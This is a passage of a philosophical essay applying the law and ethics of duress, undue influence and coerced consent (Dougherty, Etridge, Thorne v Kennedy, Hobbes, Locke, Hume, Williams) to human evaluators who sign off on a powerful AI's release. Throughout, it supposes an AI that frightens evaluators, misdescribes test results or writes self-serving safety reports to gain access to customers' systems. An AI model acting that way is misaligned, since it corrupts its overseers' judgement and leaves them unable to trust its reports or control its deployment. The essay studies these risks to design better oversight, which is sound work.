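Dougherty has since argued, in his book *Consent under Duress* (2025), that duress can partly invalidate consent, to a degree that can reflect how severe the duress is. Partly valid consent makes a wrong less serious but doesn't remove it, as fully valid consent would. He combines this with a broader account of when acting on someone's consent under duress is misconduct. That account condemns many more cases, and degrees of validity help explain why some are much worse than others. The book also discusses duress that is "merely apparent to the consent-giver", and a chapter called *In Defense of the Subjective Principles* shows that he still holds a version of the view.

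Treating defects in consent as a matter of degree helps with the ladder case. The neighbour's permission would be very slightly defective, and borrowing the ladder would be a very slight wrong. This requires the severity of duress to depend on both how likely the person thinks the penalty is and how bad it would be. A natural but crude measure is the product $pL$, where $p$ is the probability the person assigns to the penalty and $L$ is how bad it would be. This measure would treat a perceived 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 like a certain loss of $100, but it would still count a perceived 1 per cent chance of being shot as severe.

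A developer also needs to know whether it may go ahead when consent is only slightly defective. Bajaj and Tomlin would let a recipient act on partly valid consent only for a compelling independent reason, but they have severe coercion in mind. If a tiny fear leaves only a tiny part of the duty in place, an ordinary reason should be enough, such as the neighbour's need to clear his gutters. This seems the most sensible way to handle small credences, although it is less simple than the original principle.

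Perceived power makes the problem worse. The credence needed to tip the decision is $m/L$, so it falls as the feared loss grows. If the evaluator thinks the AI could do her 10,000 times as much harm as a bad approval would, a one-in-10,000 doubt about its goodwill is enough to tip the decision. If she thinks it could do almost anything, nearly any doubt is enough. People often ignore odds this small, and the principle concerns only fears that actually influenced their decision. But an evaluator who takes such odds seriously could rarely give valid consent to a very powerful AI that she had been inclined to refuse. Reassurance wouldn't help much either. Evidence that makes retaliation seem ten times less likely does no more good than cutting the harm the AI could do her to a tenth, and if its power over her keeps growing, the reassurance has to grow just as fast.

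An evaluator who favours approval anyway is in a better position, since $m$ is then negative and fear doesn't change her decision. Her consent is clearly valid if fear plays no part, as with the father's threat. Dougherty doesn't say whether it is valid if fear is one of several reasons and the others would have been sufficient. Under the rule in *Barton v Armstrong*, fear would still taint the agreement.

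### Approval because refusal seems pointless

An evaluator might sign because she thinks refusing would change nothing, even if she expects no penalty for refusing. She may believe the developer has already decided to go ahead, or that the AI will get into customers' systems whatever anyone signs. Dougherty explicitly leaves this kind of consent out of his paper because the Subjective Principle concerns penalties, though he adds that if the principle is right, a broader theory should probably look to the person's beliefs here too.

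An evaluator who thinks refusing is futile loses her reason to refuse, but she still needs a reason to sign. That reason may be trivial, such as wanting to finish the paperwork or avoid an awkward meeting, or it may be fear. If she thinks a refusal has only a probability $q$ of stopping the release, the benefit she expects from refusing falls from $m$ to $qm$, and fear tips the decision when $pL > qm$. With the earlier figures and a one-in-ten chance of being heeded, the credence in retaliation that would make her sign falls from about one in 150 to one in 1,500. If an AI seems both dangerous and unstoppable, she may therefore approve it out of fear even when she thinks retaliation is very unlikely.

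Suppose, though, that fear plays no part. Enoch's view that people consent to one thing rather than another fits this case well. The evaluator has agreed to sign rather than refuse and be ignored, but she hasn't agreed to release rather than no release, because she never thought no release was an option. If the developer owed it to her to honor a refusal, it doesn't have the consent it needs.

People can sometimes consent to what they can't prevent. A patient may be glad to have an operation that a court would have ordered anyway. Her agreement is genuine if she gives it because she wants the operation, just as the father's host wants him to stay. Approval is doubtful when someone gives it because she thinks refusal is useless. Dougherty doesn't propose it, but a natural extension of his principle would make consent invalid if the person gives it because she thinks the recipient would ignore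 a refusal, and ignoring it would wrong her.

This extension raises the same difficulty about mistaken beliefs. If the developer really would have ignored her refusal, it can hardly complain that her consent is defective. *Consent, uptake, and wronging* holds that recipients must treat consent as a constraint when they decide what to do, and this developer would not have. If the developer would have respected a refusal, however, she had a real veto. The developer may be no more to blame than Leo, but she still signed without knowing that the decision was hers.

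McJunkin (2026) considers whether, in the law of sexual consent, consent must be a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the sex. By analogy, an evaluator's signature would have to help cause the release. If the developer collects her signature after the launch date is fixed, it would fail that test even if she gave it freely and gladly. The fault would be in the process rather than in her choice, and it is much easier to detect than a hidden belief.

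People may also stop wanting what they think they can't have. The essay on the Blog of the APA links this resignation to Nietzsche's *amor fati*, the love of one's fate. An evaluator who first opposed the release might come to prefer it once it seemed inevitable, and then sign sincerely. The essay's doubts about consent concern preferences that people form to avoid punishment or because they lack information. Her resignation seems equally suspect if somebody misled her into thinking the release was inevitable, but if it really was inevitable, she may have come to terms with it.

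### When the AI is harmless

Suppose the developer learns that the evaluator signed out of fear, and knows that the AI would never have published her letters. The disagreement between Dougherty and most of his rivals then matters little. If the developer hasn't yet connected the AI to customers' systems, it would now be doing so with specific evidence of her fear. If it knew of her fear before she signed, and kept quiet so that she would sign, it acted wrongly even under the Intention Principle. Like the recipient who can see that the other person is terrified, the developer can't reply that the mistake was hers.

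The developer should therefore treat the evaluator's approval as missing, address her fear, and ask her again. Kiener argues that recipients wrong a coerced person if they could free her from the threat without undue burden and don't. In one of his cases, a tattooist could get a coercer to withdraw a threat by telephoning him, because the coercer is a fan of his work. Freeing someone from an imaginary threat may be about as easy. If the AI has no access to her letters, the developer can show her the access records. If it has access but wouldn't use it, that is much harder to show, and the developer would do better to cut off the access. Kiener doesn't expect recipients to bear severe burdens, so a developer need not dismantle a system because one evaluator remains terrified after seeing good evidence that it is safe, but it still shouldn't rely on her approval.

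A developer that learned of the evaluator's fear might also be tempted to ask for more while she was inclined to agree. Kiener's tattooist would do something similar if he charged a desperate customer five times the usual price. The customer's consent to the tattoo could still be valid, but her consent to the price would not be. Likewise, an evaluator's fear about one release would not entitle the developer to a broader approval it had added to the same form.

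The AI is badly placed to reassure the evaluator. If it told her that it didn't intend to publish her letters, it would confirm that it knows about them, and a dangerous system could send the same message. Like the boss's offer, the message might come across as a threat even if the AI meant it kindly. The AI would do better to tell the developer what it had noticed, through a channel set up for that purpose, and let the developer speak to her.

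An evaluator may not want to admit to anyone that she is afraid, and Kiener describes a case that suggests how to handle this. A man coerces his niece into agreeing to donate a kidney to her cousin. The surgeon should notice but doesn't, so he never gives her the chance to talk to him without her uncle in the room. If he had, he could have declared her incompatible as a donor under a hospital policy that covers physiological, psychological and "other" reasons and keeps the actual reason within the medical team. Kiener thinks the surgeon's failure invalidates her consent, even though the surgeon never knew about the coercion. A developer could similarly let evaluators withdraw from a test without giving a reason, using a system that the AI can't read, and record the withdrawal in a way that doesn't reveal whether they would have refused.

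## Power without a threat

An evaluator can give way to an AI, or to its developer, without expecting anyone to punish her. She may have relied on the AI's judgement for so long that she no longer forms her own, or she may think she has no right to refuse. Duress doesn't fit these cases because it requires a threatened penalty. For some of them, English and Australian courts use a separate doctrine, undue influence, which lets a person undo a transaction that someone obtained through a relationship of trust or dominance.

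### Inferring influence from the result

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In seven of them, a wife had mortgaged her share of the family home to guarantee her husband's business debts. When the bank tried to enforce the mortgage, she argued that she had signed under her husband's undue influence. Four of the seven won their appeals, though Mrs Etridge did not.

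Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, described two forms of undue influence. One is improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and it now overlaps heavily with duress. The other arises when one person takes unfair advantage of influence he has gained over another. He may not have to do anything a witness could describe, because she is already inclined to agree to whatever he proposes.

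Since there may be nothing to witness, courts let her prove her case indirectly:

1. She shows that she trusted the other person to look after her interests, or that he had gained ascendancy over her.
2. She shows that the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily explain the transaction.
3. The court may then infer that he abused his influence, unless he produces evidence that he didn't.

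In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father short of money covered his debts by getting his inexperienced children to mortgage property they were due to receive later. Nobody could prove that he had pressed them, but the judge inferred it from the circumstances. The children won because the father never came to court to offer another explanation.

In some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, but not marriage, courts take the influence for granted and don't let anyone dispute it. Even then, they suspect a transaction only if it calls for an explanation. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls said, they would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent. The worse the deal is for the weaker person, the better the explanation has to be. He thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts didn't usually call for one, because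 she may well want to support the business that provides the family's income, even if she is very anxious about it.

The same reasoning could apply to approvals of AI systems. Suppose an evaluator has worked with an AI for two years and has come to let it interpret her test results for her, which makes theirs a relationship of influence. Her approval of the system after a long conversation with it calls for an explanation if her notes record serious failures, but not if the tests went well. The developer can compare her approval with her notes without knowing what she was thinking or finding a threat in the message logs. But this comparison only catches approvals that conflict with the notes, and there will be no visible conflict if the AI also influenced which tests she ran and how she described the results.

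Lord Nicholls added that influence is "undue" only if someone misuses it. A husband may talk up the prospects of his business, but he may not give his wife an inaccurate account of what she is signing. An AI would not exert undue influence merely by arguing hard for its own release. It would come much closer to doing so if it misdescribed the test results to an evaluator who relied on it to explain them.

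Under a later Court of Appeal decision noted in *Undue Influence* (2002), she wouldn't have to prove that she would otherwise have refused. *Barton v Armstrong* set a similar rule for threats of violence.

### Independent advice

In the *Etridge* cases, the husband had influence over his wife, and the bank wanted to rely on her guarantee of his debts. A developer is in the bank's position if an AI has gained influence over the evaluator who approves it. The House of Lords held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, even if it sees no sign that anything is wrong. This is stricter than the American rule on threats by outsiders, where much depends on what the party relying on the agreement had reason to know.

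The precautions are meant to reduce the risk of a husband mistreating his wife, not to discover whether he has. Lord Nicholls thought the questions needed to discover this would outrage most wives, and that solicitors were badly placed to investigate the answers. The bank must write to the wife directly, explain why it wants her to see a solicitor and ask her to choose one. It must also give the solicitor the financial facts, along with any suspicion that she isn't acting freely. The solicitor meets her without her husband, explains what she could lose and tells her that the decision is hers alone. Once the solicitor has confirmed this in writing, the bank can normally rely on her signature, unless it knows that she didn't get proper advice or knows facts that should have made this clear.

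The solicitor's job is to advise, and the wife may go ahead with a bad bargain. The solicitor should refuse to act further only when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

The wives' lawyers complained that the existing system was a charade, in which solicitors gave perfunctory advice and the banks knew it. The Lords responded by spelling out what solicitors and banks must do, but they still allowed the wife's solicitor to act for her husband too, partly to save money. Lord Nicholls also accepted that good advice might not have "an emancipating effect". Even after good advice, someone can understand exactly what she is giving away and still be unable to refuse the person who wants it.

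*Etridge* is still among the leading cases, according to *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), and the UK Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025. An English court had already applied the principle beyond couples, to a junior employee who gave an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft.

A developer could borrow most of this procedure. Before an evaluator signs off a powerful system, she could talk to someone outside the project, in a conversation that the AI can't read. The adviser shouldn't rely on the same AI, since that would be like sharing a solicitor with the husband. Formal sign-offs are rare, so cost would be little excuse for skipping this step. The adviser could reasonably also have the power to stop the approval if he thinks the evaluator is no longer judging for herself. That goes further than the Lords did, but they were protecting a wife's freedom to risk her own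 house, whereas an evaluator's mistake mostly endangers other people.

### A prenuptial agreement

The High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) is about a woman who ignored excellent advice. Ms Thorne was 36 and had almost no money when she met Mr Kennedy online in 2006. He was a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. She moved to Australia to marry him, and he flew her parents and sister in for the wedding.

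About eleven days before the ceremony, he told her they were going to see solicitors about an agreement, and that there would be no wedding unless she signed it. It gave her nothing if they separated within three years, and a single payment of $50,000 if they separated later without children. An independent solicitor told her not to sign. Ms Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. Ms Thorne signed it four days before the wedding, and after the wedding she signed a nearly identical one, again against the solicitor's advice. The couple separated in 2011.

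The trial judge set both agreements aside for duress. Mr Kennedy's executors argued that there could be no duress because he had done nothing unlawful, and an appeal court agreed. The High Court restored the trial judge's result. Five of its seven judges said her findings really amounted to undue influence, which doesn't require the pressure to be unlawful or even improper.

They also distinguished the two by their effect on the victim's mind. Like Atiyah, they thought a person under duress can usually still weigh her options, while a person under undue influence has largely lost the ability to do so freely, although she needn't have become an automaton. Ms Thorne depended on Mr Kennedy for everything, including her right to stay in the country, and the five judges accepted that she had felt powerless to do anything but sign.

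They treated the gap between the advice she got and what she did as a sign of undue influence. That inference needs care, because if ignoring advice always showed undue influence, a person could choose freely only by doing what her adviser recommended. It is persuasive here because the terms were so bad and there was so much other evidence of her dependence.

Justice Gordon also thought the agreements should be set aside, but didn't accept that Ms Thorne's will had been impaired. Ms Thorne understood the terms and wanted the marriage, and she correctly believed that she couldn't have it without signing. Justice Gordon argued that having few options isn't the same as being unable to choose between them. The agreements were unenforceable because Mr Kennedy had exploited Ms Thorne's serious disadvantage, which he had largely created. This is unconscionable conduct under Australian law, and all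 seven judges found that it had occurred.

Justice Gordon's distinction is more useful for evaluators. In the bare-power version of the running case, the evaluator's reasoning may be sound. Claiming that the AI had overborne her will would repeat the mistake that Atiyah found in the law of duress. It makes more sense to ask whether the developer took advantage of a weakness that it had created and knew about, or should have known about. Undue influence better describes the case of an evaluator who can no longer form an opinion of the AI independent of the AI's own.

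### Claims of legal authority

Some people agree because they think they have to. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the US Supreme Court considered a search of the home of Hattie Leath, a 66-year-old Black woman who lived at the end of an isolated dirt road. Four white officers came to the door, and one told her he had a warrant. She said "Go ahead" and let them in. They found a rifle, which prosecutors used to convict her grandson of rape. When the defence challenged the search, the prosecutor chose not to rely on any warrant and argued that Mrs Leath had consented.

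Her testimony seemed to support him. According to the transcript, she said nobody had threatened her and she had let the officers search of her own free will. The Court noted that the transcript had merged the lawyers' questions with her answers, so some of the words were probably theirs. But its ruling didn't depend on what she felt. An officer who says he has a warrant is telling the occupant that she has no right to keep him out. The prosecution had to prove that she consented freely, and it couldn't do that by showing "no more than acquiescence to a claim of lawful authority". The Court reversed the conviction.

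An evaluator would be in a similar position if a manager told her that the company had already authorised a release and only needed her signature. If the claim is false, her signature gives no permission, because she signed believing she had no say in the decision. If it is true, the company should rely on that authorisation and not present her signature as a second one.

Five years later, in *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the US Supreme Court upheld a search that began with nearly the same words. A police officer in California had stopped a car with a broken headlight at about 2.40 in the morning and asked one of the six men in it, Joe Alcala, whether he could search the car. Alcala replied, "Sure, go ahead," and helped by opening the boot. Police found three stolen cheques under a seat. Nobody had claimed a right to search, and the officer described the mood as congenial.

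A federal appeal court had ruled that the prosecution had to prove Alcala knew he could refuse. The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that judges should look at all the circumstances, of which his knowledge was only one. An implied threat or covert force would still have invalidated his consent.

The Court's reasons had a lot to do with policing. It thought that prosecutors could almost never prove what a person had known, and that detailed warnings would be impractical during informal roadside encounters. It described its test of voluntariness as a compromise between the need for searches and the need to prevent coercion. So the ruling does little to support the moral claim that a person can waive a right without knowing that she has it. Justice Brennan, in dissent, found that claim incomprehensible. The Court's practical reasons also hardly apply to AI evaluations, which are scheduled in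 advance and where the developer can state on the form that the evaluator may refuse.

### Handing over a phone

Such a sentence may not help. Refusing is psychologically much harder than it seems, as Sommers explains in *Roseanna Sommers on Consent, Privacy, and the Psychology of Compliance*, which describes research she and Vanessa Bohns were about to publish in the *Yale Law Journal*.

In their first experiment, with 203 students at an American university, an experimenter asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter was another student in ordinary clothes, who explained only that the phone had to be taken outside "to check for some things". Of the 103 students, 100 complied, most of them without hesitating. The other students only imagined the same request. About 28 per cent of them said they would hand over their phones, and 14 per cent said a reasonable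 person would. The students who were actually asked also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others expected to feel.

In the second experiment, the experimenter told half the students that they had the right to refuse, and that refusing wouldn't affect their participation or payment. Of those students, 81 per cent said afterwards that they could have refused without penalty, compared with 30 per cent of the others. But 83 per cent of them still handed over their phones, compared with 90 per cent of the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With just over fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of about ten points. Still, it shows that most people may comply even when they know they can refuse.

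Sommers and Bohns (2024) repeated the work in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* and got similar results. 92 per cent complied with the phone request, while 27 per cent predicted they would. The gap also appeared when experimenters asked to search people's bags. It persisted in a more representative sample and when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

Data from outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. The Los Angeles police recorded that 16,225 of the 16,228 drivers they asked during six months of 2006 agreed to a search. People asked to guess the share who agreed put it at about 65 per cent on average. Consent did not fall after Ohio required officers to tell drivers when they were free to leave. Many of the drivers later said they hadn't believed they could leave, and the police searched some drivers even though they had refused.

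The experiments have limits. The students probably trusted the university not to let anything terrible happen to them, and they had much less to lose than a driver with drugs in the car. Perhaps some didn't mind. The researchers concede that they can't say whose answers reveal people's true preferences, but they found a hint that students had acted against their own judgement. In the second experiment, 17 of those who handed over their phones said a reasonable person wouldn't have, while only 5 of those who refused thought a reasonable person would have complied.

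Sommers and Bohns worry that judges, who are also outsiders, overestimate how freely people consent. They didn't test judges, but a developer reviewing its own sign-off process should have the same worry. Managers who have never had to refuse a release in front of the team that built it may sincerely think that anyone could. In earlier work, Bohns found that people comply less often with requests made by email or flyer than in person. It would therefore be sensible to collect verdicts privately and in writing, although nobody in these studies tested that on evaluators.

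### Fear, obligation and trust

Most students who received the warning knew that refusing carried no penalty, so fear of one can't explain why so many complied. Embarrassment is one likely reason, since refusing implies that the person asking has bad intentions. Others may have obeyed out of habit or because they felt they ought to. An evaluator can approve for similarly mixed reasons, and it matters which ones produced the approval.

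Fear of an illegitimate penalty makes her approval both bad permission and bad evidence. The effects of a sense of obligation vary more. If the developer's rules really do require her to sign once the AI has passed a fixed list of tests, she has no permission to give or withhold, but her signature is decent evidence that the AI passed. It isn't evidence about dangers that the list leaves out. If the developer led her to believe in an obligation that doesn't exist, the case is like *Bumper*, and her signature doesn't permit anything. If she came to that mistaken belief by herself, a court following *Schneckloth* might well accept her consent, but morally that seems too generous to a developer that could easily have corrected her. In both cases of mistaken belief, her signature shows what she thought the rules required, which could be quite different from her opinion of the AI.

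Trust in the AI's superior competence is the hardest motive to assess, because approval based on it can be valid permission yet almost worthless as evidence. People often give valid consent on the word of someone who knows more than they do. A patient who can't follow the details of an operation can still validly consent to a good surgeon performing it, as long as the surgeon has been honest with her and hasn't exploited her trust. Similarly, an evaluator who lets the developer proceed because she sincerely accepts the AI's analysis has waived, without being forced, whatever rights she had in the matter.

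An evaluator's approval adds nothing to an analysis she accepted without checking. If five evaluators endorse the AI's assessment of itself this way, the developer still has only one assessment, and would be wrong to count the approvals as five separate judgements that the AI is safe. This is true even if every evaluator is calm and the AI turns out to be right.

The comparison with the surgeon also fails because the patient can rely on checks that other people have already done. They have examined the surgeon, watched operations and kept records of how patients fared. The evaluator is supposed to do those checks on the AI. Competence is also a reason to believe someone only if that person is honest. A very capable AI with bad aims could write an excellent report on why it should have access to customers' systems. An evaluator who trusts the report because the AI is so capable has assumed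 that its aims are good, which is what she was hired to find out.

She should still consider the AI's analysis, because it may be much better than she is at finding faults in complicated systems, and overruling it on a hunch could make her verdicts worse. She can avoid merely repeating its conclusions by checking the claims she is able to check. She can also give more weight to faults the AI reports in itself than to its assurances that there are none, since a system trying to get released would have less reason to report its faults, though it might admit to small ones to win her trust. If she writes down her own verdict before reading the AI's analysis and a second one afterwards, the developer can see how much of her approval came from her own testing.

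## Acceptance of rulers who are feared

Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people's submission to a conqueror gives him a right to rule. A wife who mortgaged her home under her husband's influence can ask a court to release her, but people who submit to a conqueror usually can't because he controls the courts.

### Promises made to a conqueror

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes held that promises made out of fear are binding unless a law forbids keeping them. A prisoner of war who wins his release by promising a ransom must pay it, since he got his life in exchange. A weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless a new and just cause of fear arises. Even a man who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law releases him. Hobbes thought that everyone who gives up a right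 does so voluntarily, for some good, and that staying alive is such a good.

Hobbes did not think that winning a war gives the victor a right to rule. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, a captive in chains has no obligation to his captor and may justly escape or even kill him. The duty to obey begins only when the captive promises obedience and the captor trusts him with his bodily freedom. Hobbes therefore agreed with his opponents that a ruler needs consent, but he held that fear does not invalidate it.

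His best argument, also in that chapter, is that people accept a government out of fear whether they choose a sovereign because they are afraid of one another or submit to a conqueror because they are afraid of him. If fear made such agreements void, nobody under any government would have a duty to obey it.

The best reply is that it matters who caused the fear, and whether he had any right to cause it. People who are afraid of one another and choose a protector are like the man in Enoch's example who hires a bodyguard, because the protector didn't threaten them. A conqueror offers protection mainly from himself. Locke makes this objection in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he imagines a robber breaking into his house and forcing him at knifepoint to sign over his estate. The robber gains no title to it, and Locke thinks an unjust conqueror gains no more, however large his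 army. He argues that a man who extorts a promise must release the victim from it, just as a man who takes a horse by force must give it back. Until he does, the victim may choose whether to keep the promise.

Hobbes's answer to this was that, before there is any government, everyone has a right to everything, "even to one anothers body". If so, the conqueror violates nobody's rights by threatening them, and the comparison with a robber fails. Locke thought that people are born with rights to their own persons and property. So the two disagree more about whether people have rights that a conqueror could violate than about fear. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to threaten a stranger with death, even where there are no laws, should side with Locke.

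Locke also denied that forced submission becomes consent just because time passes. He held that the descendants of a conquered people may throw off the government until they can freely choose their rulers, or at least have laws that they or their representatives have freely agreed to and property that nobody can take without their consent. In contract law, a victim who stays silent after the pressure ends may lose the right to undo the agreement. But under a conqueror the pressure may last for generations, and Locke did not treat silence during that time as approval.

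Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), went further and called yielding to force "an act of necessity, not of will". Taken literally, that repeats the mistake Atiyah found in the law of duress, because a person who gives in to a threat has usually made a choice. Rousseau half admits this by adding that it is "at the most, an act of prudence". His better argument is that if strength created a right to rule, the right would disappear as soon as people could safely disobey, and it would pass to anyone stronger. A duty to obey that lasts only while people are forced to obey adds nothing to the force. Someone facing a brigand's pistol may have a good reason to hand over a purse, but has no duty to do so if they could hide it.

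Rousseau also argued that a prisoner cannot fairly exchange his liberty for his life. He saw war as a relation between states, in which soldiers are enemies only while they fight. Once they lay down their arms, nobody has a right to kill them, so the victor is offering the prisoner something that already belongs to him. The argument holds even if the prisoner thinks clearly and gets the best deal available. The same reasoning explains why the slave owner's offer to skip a beating is a threat.

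Hobbes's rule that ransom promises must be kept still has some merit. If nobody had to keep them, captors would have less reason to release prisoners, so prisoners might want the power to bind themselves. But the rule also makes capturing people more profitable. It is much harder to defend for promises of obedience than for a single payment, because the ruler can keep demanding more.

Hobbes was much stricter about evidence than about promises. In the same chapter where he argues that a frightened prince must keep his treaty, he denies that accusations made under torture count as testimony. What a tortured man says "tendeth to the ease of him that is Tortured", and he will say it whether or not it is true. At most, it might help investigators decide where to look next. So a person could accept Hobbes's account of covenants, and agree that a terrified population has given its conqueror a right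 to rule, without treating what its people say about him as evidence that he rules well.

### Staying aboard the ship

Most people have never promised to obey their government, but defenders of government by consent often say that people agree to it tacitly by staying in the country. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he would drown if he left.

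Hume had another objection, which would apply even if leaving were easy. He thought that people can tacitly consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance to their government by birth rather than by choice, so they don't tacitly consent by staying. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Mrs Leath and the officer who claimed to have a warrant.

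Hume also imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful royal family and keeps such tight military control for ten or twelve years that nobody rebels or even complains. The people secretly hate him, and they are overjoyed when an army restores their old prince. Yet they lived in the country and obeyed under both rulers, which is supposed to show tacit consent. Their obedience therefore can't show which ruler they accepted.

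The usurper doesn't need many supporters. Hume observed that even the people who carry out his orders may want him gone, but each is afraid to act because none knows what the others intend. Their silence then makes everyone else more cautious. (Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the support for authoritarian rulers is sincere.)

People can also be glad about a change of government without having had a choice. After the English revolution of 1688, a majority of about seven hundred people settled the succession for nearly ten million. Hume didn't doubt that most of the ten million were content, but he pointed out that the new government would have punished anyone who refused to submit. Their contentment was some evidence in favour of the settlement, but it didn't give the new king his authority.

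Hume concluded that governments must usually get their authority from something other than consent. He called consent the best foundation for a government where it exists, but thought it almost never does, since nearly all governments began with conquest or usurpation. He thought people should obey government because society couldn't survive otherwise, and that they should keep promises for the same reason, so basing the duty to obey on a promise adds an unnecessary step. On this account, a feared ruler might have a claim to obedience, but it would come from the order he keeps rather than from his subjects' consent.

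Locke could accept Hume's history and conclude that few governments are legitimate. Hume thought this conclusion absurd because it conflicts with what nearly everyone believes, and he held that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions. But Hume also explained that a new ruler governs by force, and that over the years people get used to his family and come to think of it as rightful. If long rule produces the belief that the ruler is entitled to rule, that belief is weak evidence that he is entitled to it.

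### Acceptance produced by power

The philosopher Bernard Williams tried to deal with this problem in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2019). He began, as Hobbes did, with the need for order, safety and trust, which he called the first political question because a society can't settle any others without them. A tyrant can keep order by terrorising people, but government was supposed to save them from terror, so a state that rules by it adds to the problem it was meant to solve.

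Williams therefore proposed the Basic Legitimation Demand, which requires a state to be able to offer an acceptable justification of its power to every person it claims a right to coerce. He illustrated this with the Helots, whom the ancient Spartans held in subjection and openly treated as enemies. In at least one period, new Spartan officials formally declared war on them. The Helots' revolts were simply attempts to fight back. A state that claims such people as its subjects, but leaves them with almost no protection from its officials or anyone else, can give them no reason not to revolt. A state can meet the demand without being liberal or democratic, as long as its justification makes sense to the people who live under it.

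Williams thought the demand came from the nature of politics, not from an outside moral theory. Critics accused him of relying on unstated moral claims anyway. Hall (2015) rejects that accusation in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*.

A ruler could easily meet the demand by teaching everyone to accept his justification. Williams ruled this out with his Critical Theory Principle, under which acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the same coercive power it is supposed to justify. The principle is mainly about sincere belief, because subjects who only pretend to accept the justification haven't accepted it.

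This depends on what "produced" means. Every state influences its citizens through schools, laws and public ceremonies, so if any influence were enough to "produce" acceptance, no acceptance of any government would count. It also can't be enough that people would not accept the government without its power. Suppose they accept it because its police made the streets safe by coercing criminals. Coercion then helped produce their acceptance, but safe streets are a good reason to accept a government.

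In that case, the government's power has created a fact that gives people a reason to accept it. Indoctrination creates the belief directly, whether or not the facts support it. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether support would fall if the streets became dangerous again. People who accepted the government because it kept them safe would start to doubt it, while thoroughly indoctrinated people would go on praising it. This test has at least one gap. A ruler who secretly paid the criminals and then arrested them would also win support that depended on the facts, even though he had caused the danger himself.

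It is also unclear how much of the acceptance must come from power. Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) describes a person who discovers that somebody's power is the "sole reason" she accepts a moral claim, and who then has no reason to go on accepting it. If power has to be the only reason, nearly every regime escapes the objection, since even brutal ones usually give people some other reason to accept them, such as building roads. The rule in *Barton v Armstrong*, under which one reason among several is enough, would be too strict here, because state influence is among the reasons for almost everyone's political views. It seems more sensible to ask whether people would still accept the government after learning how they came to accept it. Williams suggested something similar when he imagined disadvantaged people reflecting on what they had been taught and asking whether they had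 any independent way to judge their teachers' authority.

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as a test of whether beliefs are well founded. Subjects who trust their ruler only because teachers who work for him told them to are reasoning in a circle, since they must already trust him to rely on those teachers. The subjects also have reason to be suspicious, because a ruler wants them to think well of him whether or not he deserves it.

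But Aytac argues that a belief can fail this test even if nobody has dominated the people who hold it. Suppose a ruler discriminates against a minority, the outsiders, and this makes the majority feel strongly that they belong to the same group as the ruler. These insiders come to accept his rule out of loyalty to the group. His power has produced their acceptance, and their reasoning is bad. But he has coerced only the outsiders, and he may sincerely share the insiders' bias. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who feels safer after the police arrest a violent man, and who then becomes careless about other dangers. The arrest has affected her judgement, but nobody has coerced her.

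Aytac therefore adds a condition. Acceptance fails to count only if the power being justified is its sole cause and the ruler has exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. Compulsory schooling that indoctrinates children meets this condition because the state forces them to attend. Censorship also meets it, because a government that intimidates newspapers prevents their readers from learning facts that the government itself knows.

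Whether this is an improvement depends on what the acceptance is supposed to prove. Aytac seems right that the ruler may not dominate the insiders. But if their praise is supposed to show that he governs well, the extra condition should be dropped, because their opinion is equally unreliable whether he coerced them or flattered them by mistreating someone else. Aytac is also willing to call such a regime partly legitimate, with respect to the people who accept it. That is hard to agree with when they accept it only because it persecutes their neighbours.

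### Filtering public opinion

In *Critical Responsiveness*, Rossi (2024) wants to make the idea useful to people who study public opinion. Many social scientists follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating a government as legitimate if people believe it is. They often measure how closely its policies match what the public wants. A close match might mean the government listens to the public, but it could also mean the public has learned to want what the government does.

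Rossi proposes filtering people's beliefs by how they were formed before counting them, because nobody should be a judge in his own case. A journal editor would be reckless to rely on a review that he knew the article's own author had written, even if she is its best critic. Similarly, the belief that "father knows best" deserves little trust if fathers with great power over their families have taught it to their children. Rossi only needs to show that this way of forming beliefs is unreliable, not that such families are unjust.

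Researchers could apply the filter by tracing where a belief came from, or by looking for official stories that conflict with the evidence. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, justified its rule partly with claims about ethnic origins that historians and ethnographers easily refuted. A false story doesn't prove that power produced people's belief in it, but it is a good reason to investigate. Rossi doesn't conclude that a belief is false just because it has a bad origin. The filter removes one reason for supporting the government, but others may remain.

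Amanda Greene and Ilaria Cozzaglio have objected that rulers always help to create their own support, and that a theory meant to describe politics realistically should not disqualify that support. Rossi replies that people can't tell whether their government has really replaced terror with order if it has distorted their view of it. This seems a good answer about evidence. Rossi also accepts its radical consequences: the more unequal a society is, the less its members' approval of their institutions counts, and this could apply to families and economies as well as to states.

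The filter can only remove opinions, so if a regime has shaped what nearly everyone thinks, almost nothing may be left, and researchers still won't know what people would have thought without its influence. Rossi suggests that any beliefs that remain should determine whether a government is legitimate, because the people who live under it know best what its power does to them, but offers this more as a topic for further research than as a firm conclusion. Fear is a separate problem because Weber didn't count obedience out of fear as belief in legitimacy. Researchers therefore have to find out what frightened people believe before they can filter those beliefs.

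### Power that nobody uses

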